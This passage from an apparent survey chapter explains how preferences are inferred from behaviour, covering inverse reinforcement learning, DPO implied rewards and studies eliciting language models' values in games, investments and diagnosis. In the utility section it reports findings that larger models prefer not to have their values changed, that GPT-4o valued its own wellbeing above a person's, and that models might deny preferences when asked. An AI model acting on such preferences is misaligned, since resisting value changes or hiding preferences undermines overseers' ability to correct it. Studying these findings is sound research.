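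### Objectives and ways of planning

Random error is only one reason why behaviour may not match values. People also forget things, look only a few steps ahead and give too much weight to the present. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about an agent without knowing its reward function or its "planner", the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the whole policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

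Their first theorem is that every reward function fits the observed policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Their formal setting has one definite action in each situation, but the same argument works for exact action probabilities, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce those too. Adding more scenarios doesn't help, because for any reward function, some planner still matches the agent's behavior in all of them.

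Consider a chess master who nearly always wins. The natural explanation is that the master wants to win and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit every move equally well:

- The master has no goals, and the planner just outputs the master's moves.

- The planner takes the move with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever move the master in fact makes and 0 for any other.

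- The planner takes the move with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever move the master makes and 0 for any other.

The natural explanation also has a mirror image, in which the master wants to lose but plans so badly that they do the exact opposite of what would achieve it. The softmax rule allows the same reversal, because changing the sign of every value and of λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ruling out a negative noise scale is a reasonable assumption about the agent, but it can't be confirmed from the probabilities.

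If every reward function is possible, then any policy followed by an assistant trying to serve such a person will, under at least one reward function, fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation of their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the planner and the reward function. Applying a planner to a reward function takes little code, so a program that describes any fitting pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate explanations need only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs also takes little code, so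 the explanation that an agent wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to win.

The argument requires a programming language in which these steps are short. An artificial language could encode the correct pair as a single character and every other pair as a very long string.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct explanation of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that a full account of human irrationality must include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that a person's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

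These arguments are about people and may not apply to every machine. If a chess program consists of a search procedure and a scoring rule, the shortest description of its moves might be those two parts. A reader would find the planner and the reward function in that description, even though its length alone gives no reason to divide it there.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly infer one another's wishes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because no one can learn them from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data.

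Another approach uses partial knowledge of the planner. Evans and colleagues modelled particular human biases, such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred them together with preferences. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data first and then the reward function, and concluded, according to Skalse and Abate, that this involves significant practical difficulties.

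The two-step approach may suit language models better than people, because a researcher can instruct a model to pursue a known objective and watch how well it plans. The researcher then has to assume that the model plans the same way when it pursues its own objectives. That assumption would fail if the model tried harder at some objectives than others.

### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

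Any practical assumption about an agent's planning will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake affects the inferred objective. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which mistakes are harmless for an observer who has unlimited data and wants a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function. If this observer uses the softmax rule, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value for λ, provided the true λ is the same in every state.

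An observer who only wants to infer the best policy can tolerate more mistakes about how the agent chooses actions. Skalse and Abate show this for an observer who assumes a version of the softmax rule in which the agent values each action as though it would act perfectly from then on. The observer still infers the best policy correctly, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The agent that usually takes A although B is worth more doesn't meet this condition. If the observer instead assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any mistake in that assumption can lead to the wrong policy.

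*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the resulting errors. Its scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 or more away from the true one.

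Suppose, for example, that the true discount factor of the robot with two rooms is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. Because of reward shaping, many reward functions fit the robot's behaviour, and one of them includes a potential of −1,000 for the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards this potential adds cancel and have no effect. With 0.89, they leave a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in the kitchen, far more than the kitchen is worth. A machine that maximised this reward function with the true discount factor would avoid the kitchen, which the robot likes.

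An observer could prevent this by assuming that the reward depends only on the room. The same small mistake about the discount factor would then lead the observer to infer that the kitchen is worth 0.99 more than the study, instead of 1 more. The theorem describes what can happen when the observer allows every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set may avoid the problem. But the narrower set must include the true reward function, and the data may not show whether it does.

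Small errors in the probabilities can be just as serious. Suppose λ = 1, and one agent values A 0.002 more than B and another values it 0.002 less. They choose A with probabilities 0.5005 and 0.4995, so a measurement error of a tenth of a percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which probabilities change smoothly with rewards has this weakness. The reversal can matter when λ is unknown, because the observer can't tell whether agents with nearly even probabilities hardly care about the choice or care a great deal and choose very noisily.

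These are worst cases, and typical errors may be smaller. In experiments with several models of human bias, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

### Estimating preferences and imperfect decisions together

Abels and colleagues tried to jointly estimate what language models value and how well they pursue it. They had three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, play three economic games for one to five rounds each. Players contributed to a shared benefit in one game, contributed to prevent a shared loss in another, and drew on a common resource in the third. In every round, each model chose a number from 0 to 10, playing with a scripted partner whose strategy the model knew.

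The utility function includes the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. The probability of an action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)·p_full(a) + ω·p_one(a)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of available actions. The two probabilities in the square brackets follow the softmax rule, p_full for a model that plans for all remaining rounds and p_one for a model that considers only the current round. The parameter ω is the chance of planning for only one round, and ε is the chance of a lapse. The noise scale, a discount factor and a tendency to repeat the previous action complete the model of behaviour.

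To test the estimates, Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 23 characters with known priorities, such as one that cares only about the environment. The estimated weights correlated with the instructed priorities at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but individual estimates were less accurate. The average estimated weight on money was 0.47 for characters that should have had 0.33, and 0.48 for those that should have had 0.50. The purely environmental character had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but only 0.42 in the game with a common resource.

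The combined model predicted new choices better than one that fixed the preferences at their instructed values and estimated only the behaviour. It also generally did better than one that estimated only the preferences and assumed near-perfect planning. When Abels and colleagues fitted a model to one game and applied it to another, it usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as a model that assumed perfect planning with the instructed preferences.

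Good predictions don't prove that the division between preferences and planning is correct. Abels and colleagues transferred both parts together, and a version of each fitted model with all the signs reversed would have made exactly the same predictions in every game. Their method excludes this version by requiring a positive noise scale. It also assumes, unless the data indicate otherwise, that the AI models usually plan ahead, rarely lapse and choose with little noise. These are reasonable normative assumptions, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but they influence the result. Abels and colleagues accept that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. The low environmental weight in the common resource game could mean that the AI models followed their instructions less closely there, or that the assumed planner described them less well.

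One comparison by Abels and colleagues removes part of this ambiguity. They gave the same models a set of standard questions about dividing money and supporting environmental causes, without assigning them a character. The models' answers implied that they gave the partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but in the games they played as if almost only their own earnings mattered. Poor planning might explain such a gap in a long game, so Abels and colleagues looked at the last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three models still earned more for themselves in every game than their answers had predicted.

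## Estimating a language model's preferences from its output probabilities

An observer who infers a person's values from their choice probabilities has to assume how those values produce the choices. With a language model, the observer may also know how developers trained it. Developers commonly train a model to imitate text, then adjust it to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If this second stage reaches its optimum, an exact equation relates the reward to the model's probabilities, so the observer can infer the reward from the probabilities.

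### The reward implied by training

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives that answer. The model before reward training is the reference policy, π_ref. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where the average is over the policy's own answers. The first term is the reward. The second is the penalty, which averages to zero if the policy hasn't moved and grows as it moves away, and β sets how heavily it counts. The reward usually comes from another model that is only accurate for familiar kinds of answer, so the penalty keeps the policy where the reward can be trusted.

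To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Substituting this turns the quantity above into β ln Z(x) − β ln(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)). The policy can't affect the first part, and the second part averages to at most zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and taking logarithms gives its reward:

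r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this relation to simplify training. People compare pairs of answers, and under the softmax rule these comparisons depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model until the rewards implied by its probabilities fit the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still presents this relation as the key idea behind the method.

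Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The implied reward of B exceeds that of A by

β[ln(0.3/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.9)] = 1.35β.

Training rewarded answer B, but the trained model still gives A more than twice as often as B. An observer who applied the softmax rule to the trained model alone would infer that A is worth 0.85λ more than B.

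### Which of the two is the objective

Both descriptions fit the model because a policy at the optimum acts exactly like a softmax agent with noise scale β that values each answer at r + β ln π_ref. In the example, the reference policy contributes 2.20 to the log-odds in favour of A and the reward contributes 1.35 in favour of B, which leaves 0.85 in favour of A.

If the objective is what the model's behaviour promotes, the combined figure of 0.85 describes it better, because that figure predicts the next answer. The implied reward predicts the effect of further training. For example, if the developers halved β and trained to the new optimum, the log-odds would become 2.20 − 2.70 = −0.50, and the model would answer B 62 per cent of the time.

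Subtracting the reference policy makes sense if A was more probable only because its wording is more common in the training text. But the reference policy can also contain values. Suppose it refuses to help plan a burglary 99.9 per cent of the time, and reward training leaves that figure unchanged. The implied rewards of helping and refusing are then equal, and an observer relying on them would conclude that the model is indifferent between the two.

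The result also depends on which earlier model serves as the reference. If developers train a model in three stages, comparing the final model with the original gives the combined effect of all three, while comparing it with the model from the end of the second stage gives only the effect of the last. People outside the company often cannot access any of the earlier models.

### Comparing prompts

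The term β ln Z(x) is a separate unknown constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same comparisons and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If the developers of the refund model had added 100 to the reward of every possible answer to an angry customer, the probabilities of its answers would be the same. We therefore cannot tell from those probabilities whether the reward is higher for dealing with angry customers or polite ones. The robot with two rooms had the same ambiguity, with one unknown number per state.

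Direct preference optimisation in effect sets Z(x) to 1, which in the example gives A a reward of −0.25β and B a reward of 1.10β. This is a convention and adds no evidence. Reward gaps within one prompt can still be compared with those within another, as long as β was the same for both. To compare the prompts themselves, an observer would have to present both situations in a single choice, for instance by asking the model which of two customers it would take next.

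### Training that stops early

Every policy that gives each answer some probability is optimal for some reward function, so the formula always yields a reward and cannot be used to detect that training stopped too soon. If the developers' reward favours B by 3β, the optimal model would answer B 69 per cent of the time. If they stop training when B reaches 30 per cent, the formula gives a gap of 1.35β, less than half the true gap.

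If all gaps shrank in the same proportion, their ratios would still be right. But training may get much further on prompts that come up often, in which case the implied rewards partly measure how much training the model had on each kind of prompt.

Training on some answers also affects others unevenly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implied rewards with those from a separate output that scores an answer from the model's internal representation of it, using the same language models and training data for both. The implied rewards depended more on the particular words in an answer, and raising one answer's reward could leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. The separate output was usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated answers, but the implied rewards did as well or better on new subjects such as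 mathematics and code.

Another of their experiments shows that an implied reward can differ greatly from behaviour. They trained a billion-parameter model to distinguish routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start from routes that do not. The implied reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the relative change in probability. If the probability of a correct answer rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its implied reward rises by 2.3β, but nobody would notice a difference in behaviour. An observer with the exact probabilities can therefore detect what training favoured even when counting the model's choices would reveal nothing, but it is a stretch to say that the model's behaviour promotes it.

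### Rewards from ordinary text prediction

Some researchers extract a reward from models that have only learned to predict text. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such model contains an "endogenous reward" equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recordings. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a similar argument and concludes that a model's scores are action values, in the sense of the softmax agent's q(s, a).

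The calculation treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Without discounting and with λ = 1, a token's reward is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all possible tokens at the next position. Most terms cancel when these rewards are added over a whole answer. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is the log-probability of the answer plus a number that depends only on the prompt. So for complete answers to the same prompt, the endogenous reward ranks more probable answers higher.

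The split of the total reward among the tokens is less certain. Adding 5 to every score at one position changes no probabilities, but it moves 5 units of reward from the preceding token to the token at that position. Training to predict text depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the split. This ambiguity is another case of reward shaping, in a setting where each token leads to exactly one next state.

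According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof by Li and colleagues assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. The inferred reward is then that of the people who wrote the text, but much of what people write is not expert. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that accurately predicts people's answers would give the misconception a probability of 50 per cent, and the method would infer that it is as rewarding as the truth.

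Using log-probabilities as a reward for further training exposes another weakness. The token with the highest reward is always the one that was already most probable, so training favours bland, predictable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this triviality bias and corrects it by comparing a model trained on good examples of the task with a more general model, which reintroduces a kind of reference policy.

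### Twelve models choosing investments

An observer can also infer a model's preferences without its training history, by offering it choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models which portfolio they preferred in each of several pairs of investment portfolios. Each prompt gave both portfolios' expected annual returns and standard deviations, which measure how far returns typically stray from the average. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next token, A or B, was its choice. None of the models reasoned before choosing.

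Seven of the models were open, so the researchers could read the scores of both letters directly and get the exact log-odds from one run per prompt. For the five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly repeated each prompt and counted the choices, using 20 repetitions per prompt for the main estimates.

Buchanan and Foster point out that the formula that turns scores into token probabilities is the economists' softmax rule, with scores as values and temperature as the noise scale. For a single token this is true by construction, whatever the token means. It is also true when a model completes a weather forecast, where a high probability for "rain" is no evidence that the model wants rain. The formula therefore doesn't show that the scores behave like values, but experiments can test whether they do.

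Many models favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. Suppose portfolio X scores 1.9 higher than Y when X comes first, and Y scores 0.5 higher than X when Y comes first. Without a correction, the model would seem to prefer whichever portfolio is listed first. If being listed first adds the same amount in both orders, the preference for X is half the difference between these two margins, 0.7, and the bonus for coming first is half their sum, 1.2.

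The researchers assumed that a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in percentage points, has the value

m − b(m² + s²),

where b measures aversion to risk. A gap in value then produces a gap in scores κ times as large. The fitted weights on the two parts of the formula give b as a ratio, in which κ cancels.

All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates of b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a difference large enough to change decisions. For example, suppose one portfolio has a 6 per cent return with a standard deviation of 20 and another has a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 40. With the position bonus removed, the fitted formulas give the riskier portfolio a probability of 0.65 for Qwen and 0.30 for Ministral.

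The scale κ varied much more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B. Like the noise scale, κ doesn't distinguish strong preferences from consistent choices.

### Order and menu effects

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices fit a stable set of preferences. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six tests.

| What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
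| Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk (monotonicity) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves (continuity) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank three portfolios without going in a circle (transitivity) | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Put all its probability on the letters offered (completeness) | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Keep the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins the menu (independence from irrelevant alternatives) | 0.122 | 0.920 |
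| Treat two identical portfolios equally (reflexivity) | 0.000 | 0.836 |

The models did very well on tests of how they rank portfolios but often did badly on tests of how strongly they prefer one portfolio to another. Their strength of preference was unstable, although probabilities were supposed to reveal it where ordinary choices could not.

The failures on irrelevant alternatives are possible because the softmax formula guarantees that the odds between two tokens don't depend on any third only within a single prompt. Describing a third portfolio makes a new prompt, and the model computes new logits for all the options. The lowest score, 0.122, corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, which multiplies the odds by about 15. The highest score, 0.920, corresponds to a shift of 0.16.

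However, these scores partly reflect κ. Gemma 4, whose scores respond strongly to everything, has the lowest, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores respond weakly, has the highest. Dividing each shift by the model's κ gives a rough estimate of the extra return that would move the scores equally far if risk (m² + s²) stayed the same. This is 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, so by this measure the irrelevant portfolio distorted Llama's preferences more.

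Position had the strongest effect when a choice was close. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, position never determined the open models' choice. They chose the same position in both orders in 14 per cent of pairs when a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent when the portfolios were about equally good. An observer can't simply leave out close choices, because they are also the most informative about the rate at which a model trades return against risk.

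Rewording the question changed the estimates of risk aversion, in some cases drastically. The table gives b for the seven open models under the original wording, a compact version without full sentences, and a version with neutral synonyms.

| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
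| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Every estimate is positive, so the finding of risk aversion still holds. But Llama 3.1 8B is among the most risk-averse models under the original wording and almost risk-neutral under the compact one. The standard error of its original estimate is only 0.0004, but that measures how well the formula fits menus in one wording. An observer who tried no other wording would be far too confident in the result.

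Buchanan and Foster also let four of the open models explain their thinking before choosing. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40 per cent in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The position effect grew in all four, and in one it switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. The single-token figures therefore describe only a model's immediate response.

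The researchers also tested their estimator on a preference they knew. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards b = 0.0001 and another towards b = 0.0045, then estimated b from menus the models had not seen. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The errors are small, although larger than the reported standard errors would suggest. The test shows that the estimator can recover a pattern that training has put into the scores, but not that the same preference would guide the model in other tasks, such as managing a real account.

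### Utilities from sampled choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of values. The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders and averaged the results.

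Instead of the softmax rule, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. Some outcomes can therefore be noisier than others, which a single λ doesn't allow. A program chose which pairs to ask about next, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

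A single list of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results than those of smaller models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This result is the best evidence that the utilities describe more than how the models answer A-or-B questions, though the models were still only describing choices in imaginary situations.

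Some of the values were disturbing. By the researchers' estimates, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also showed stronger preferences against future changes to their values.

The exchange rates also depend on the assumed shape of the utility curve. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + c. If two countries have the same a, a rate of ten to one means that changing the country adds as much utility as saving ten people instead of one. A strong national preference could produce this rate, but so could near-indifference to the number of people saved. Suppose all outcomes are equally noisy, and a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 56 per cent of the time. If it also chooses ten American lives over one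 American life only 56 per cent of the time, the rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life, although neither preference is strong.

### Two ways of correcting for order

Mazeika and colleagues also found position effects. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. The researchers interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50 per cent preference for each outcome, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

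Buchanan and Foster averaged log-odds, and averaging probabilities instead can lead to a different conclusion about whether a preference exists. Suppose a model's log-odds favour X by 0.7, and coming first adds 5 to an option's log-odds. The model chooses X 99.7 per cent of the time when X comes first and 1.3 per cent when it comes second. The average is 50.5 per cent, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.7, equivalent to choosing X 67 per cent of the time. Ten samples in each order would usually miss this preference, so only an observer who can read the model's scores has much chance of finding it.

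Whether 0.7 or indifference describes the model better depends on what the description is used for. The model's choices hardly depend on X and Y in this format, but they might depend on them a good deal in a format without the position bonus.

### Adding a neutral answer

To check whether the utilities depended on how they asked, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, changed the spelling, phrasing and option labels, and inserted long passages of computer code. For the two models tested, GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. However, preferences between outcomes with similar utilities could still have changed a lot, because large differences in utility, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid, can keep the overall correlation high. All the versions also forced the model to choose.

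In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries from the original exchange rates. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. When they added a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

The same researchers also put survey questions about values to five models and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the full answer. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles, asking them for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

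Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these are largely constructed in response to the question format. The neutral answers make it hard to describe the exchange rates as a settled ranking of human lives. But training may have taught GPT-4o to give the egalitarian answer whenever one is available, and a weaker preference may still affect its forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright. An observer could test for true indifference by adding one life to one side. A model that values all lives equally should then choose the side with more lives, whereas one that avoids comparing countries would probably stay neutral.

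## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

Buchanan and Foster told their models how much each portfolio was likely to earn and how widely its returns would vary. In most real decisions, the agent has to judge the likely results of its actions for itself. The probability that it takes an action then depends on its beliefs about those results as well as on its values, and an observer who doesn't know the beliefs can easily mistake one for the other.

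### Two doctors who act alike

Suppose Dr Lee and Dr Moss each have to decide whether to treat patients for a disease when no further test is available. Lee thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and gives them costs of 4 and 1. Moss thinks they are equally bad, at 2.5 each. If a doctor believes that a patient has the disease with probability p, treating is better than not treating by

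p × (cost of a missed case) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

This is zero when p = 1/(1 + R), where R is the harm of a missed case divided by the harm of a false alarm. Lee therefore breaks even at a risk of 20 per cent and Moss at 50 per cent. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for medical treatment in general, with R as the net benefit of treating a sick patient divided by the net harm of treating a healthy one.

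Now suppose Moss always puts the risk 30 percentage points higher than Lee does. The last column of the table uses the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1.

| Risk according to Lee | Risk according to Moss | Advantage of treating, for either doctor | Probability of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.88 |

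The two doctors are equally likely to treat any given patient, so an observer could collect exact probabilities for any number of such patients without learning which doctor worries more about missed cases. New information would affect them differently. If a reliable source puts a patient's risk at 20 per cent and both doctors accept this, Lee still treats with probability 0.50, but Moss's probability falls to 0.18. Better risk estimates would therefore change what Moss does, while Lee would keep treating the same patients unless Lee's values changed.

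Economists have faced the same problem in experiments on fairness. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum of money with another player. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence that proposers care about fairness. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows that selfish proposers may also offer half if they expect low offers to be refused. The table gives the best offer out of 100 dollars for two kinds of proposer under three beliefs.

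| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Proposer who wants the most money | Proposer who values the product of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% as the offer rises from 0 to 50 dollars | 25 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from 0 to 50 dollars | 50 | 50 |
| Rises from 0% to 100% as the offer rises from 0 to 100 dollars | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split. Abels and colleagues point out that a language model's cooperation in such games is just as ambiguous, since it may come from concern for the other player, hope of getting something in return, or a mistaken belief about how the other player will behave.

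### Asking about the world as well as the choice

Economists have usually handled this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski considers that assumption implausible in many settings. In a 1994 survey, American men in the labour force put the chance of a burglary at their home in the next year at 16 per cent on average, and women put it at 17 per cent. A year later, about 5 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women in a new sample reported a burglary. An observer who assumed correct beliefs and inferred the cost of a burglary from purchases of alarms could overstate that cost by a factor of three to six.

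Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest, 2008) did this for the ultimatum game with a large representative sample of Dutch people. Its model predicted proposers' decisions much better with the proposers' own stated expectations than with the assumption that proposers had accurate expectations.

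The observer has to ask about every belief that affects the choice. Suppose a treatment does 1 unit of harm to anyone who receives it, and the untreated disease does 5. For a doctor who believes the treatment always works, its net benefit to a sick patient is 4, and treating and not treating are equally good when the risk of disease is 20 per cent. For a doctor with the same values who thinks the treatment prevents only half the disease's harm, the net benefit is 1.5 and the break-even risk is 40 per cent. An observer who asked only about the risk of disease would wrongly conclude that the second doctor cared less about sick patients.

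### Recovering a model's costs from its diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the remedy to language models. They tested GPT-5 Thinking (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The cases for the first two tasks came from patient data, and those for the other two came from probability models that clinicians specified.

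For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They classified the answers as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring.

They then used the softmax rule to find the costs that best explained the decisions. If p is the stated probability, diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and ruling the condition out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Deferring has a fixed cost. The researchers interpreted only the ratios of these three costs, because the noise scale is unknown.

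For example, suppose a model rules out the condition when its stated risk is below 12.5 per cent, diagnoses it above 50 per cent and defers in between. At 50 per cent, deferring and diagnosing have the same expected loss, so the loss from deferring is half the loss from a false positive. At 12.5 per cent, deferring and ruling out the condition have the same expected loss, so the loss from deferring is an eighth of the loss from a false negative. The thresholds therefore imply that a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive.

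The researchers also asked the models to state the three costs, once for each condition in general and once for each patient. To compare the stated and inferred costs, they calculated how often the model had chosen the action with the lowest expected cost under each set.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
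| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of the decisions, while the stated costs matched 24 to 60 per cent. For all the models, the stated ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost tended to be higher than the ratio inferred from their decisions.

The comparison favours the inferred costs, partly because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. Some models also deferred on almost every patient in some tasks. A very low cost of deferring explains this behaviour almost perfectly but gives little information about how the model weighs the two kinds of mistake. This may be why the inferred costs matched 98.6 per cent of GPT-5's decisions about diabetes at minimal reasoning, where its stated costs matched none. For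 Llama, the inferred costs did better than the costs stated for each patient by less than one percentage point.

The wording of the question matters even more. The researchers told the models they were helping design a decision support system, and asked what the relative costs "should be". A model could accurately describe the right costs for a clinic and still apply different ones itself, as a doctor might. The results therefore show that these answers poorly predict the models' decisions, but not that the models would fail to describe their own priorities if asked.

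The study's method also differs from inferring an objective from action probabilities, because the models stated a cost function rather than how likely they were to diagnose each patient. An agent might be bad at putting its priorities into numbers but good at predicting its decisions in individual cases. To test this, researchers would have to ask a model for the probability that it would diagnose, rule out or defer for each patient, fit costs to those forecasts, and compare those costs with the ones fitted to its decisions.

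### Putting the probability in the prompt

An observer might avoid having to elicit beliefs by stating the risk in the scenario, as in the case where both doctors accepted that the risk was 20 per cent. Yamin and colleagues tried this with a reference probability calculated from the data or the clinicians' models. In another version, they gave the AI model the probability it had stated in a separate conversation.

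When the prompt included a model's own estimate, its decisions became much more consistent, and the newly inferred costs matched 85 to 100 per cent of them. But because the models made more definite decisions, the inferred cost of deferring had risen relative to that of a mistake. A model's own estimate adds no information about the patient, so reading it should have made no difference if the model had already been acting on it with fixed values.

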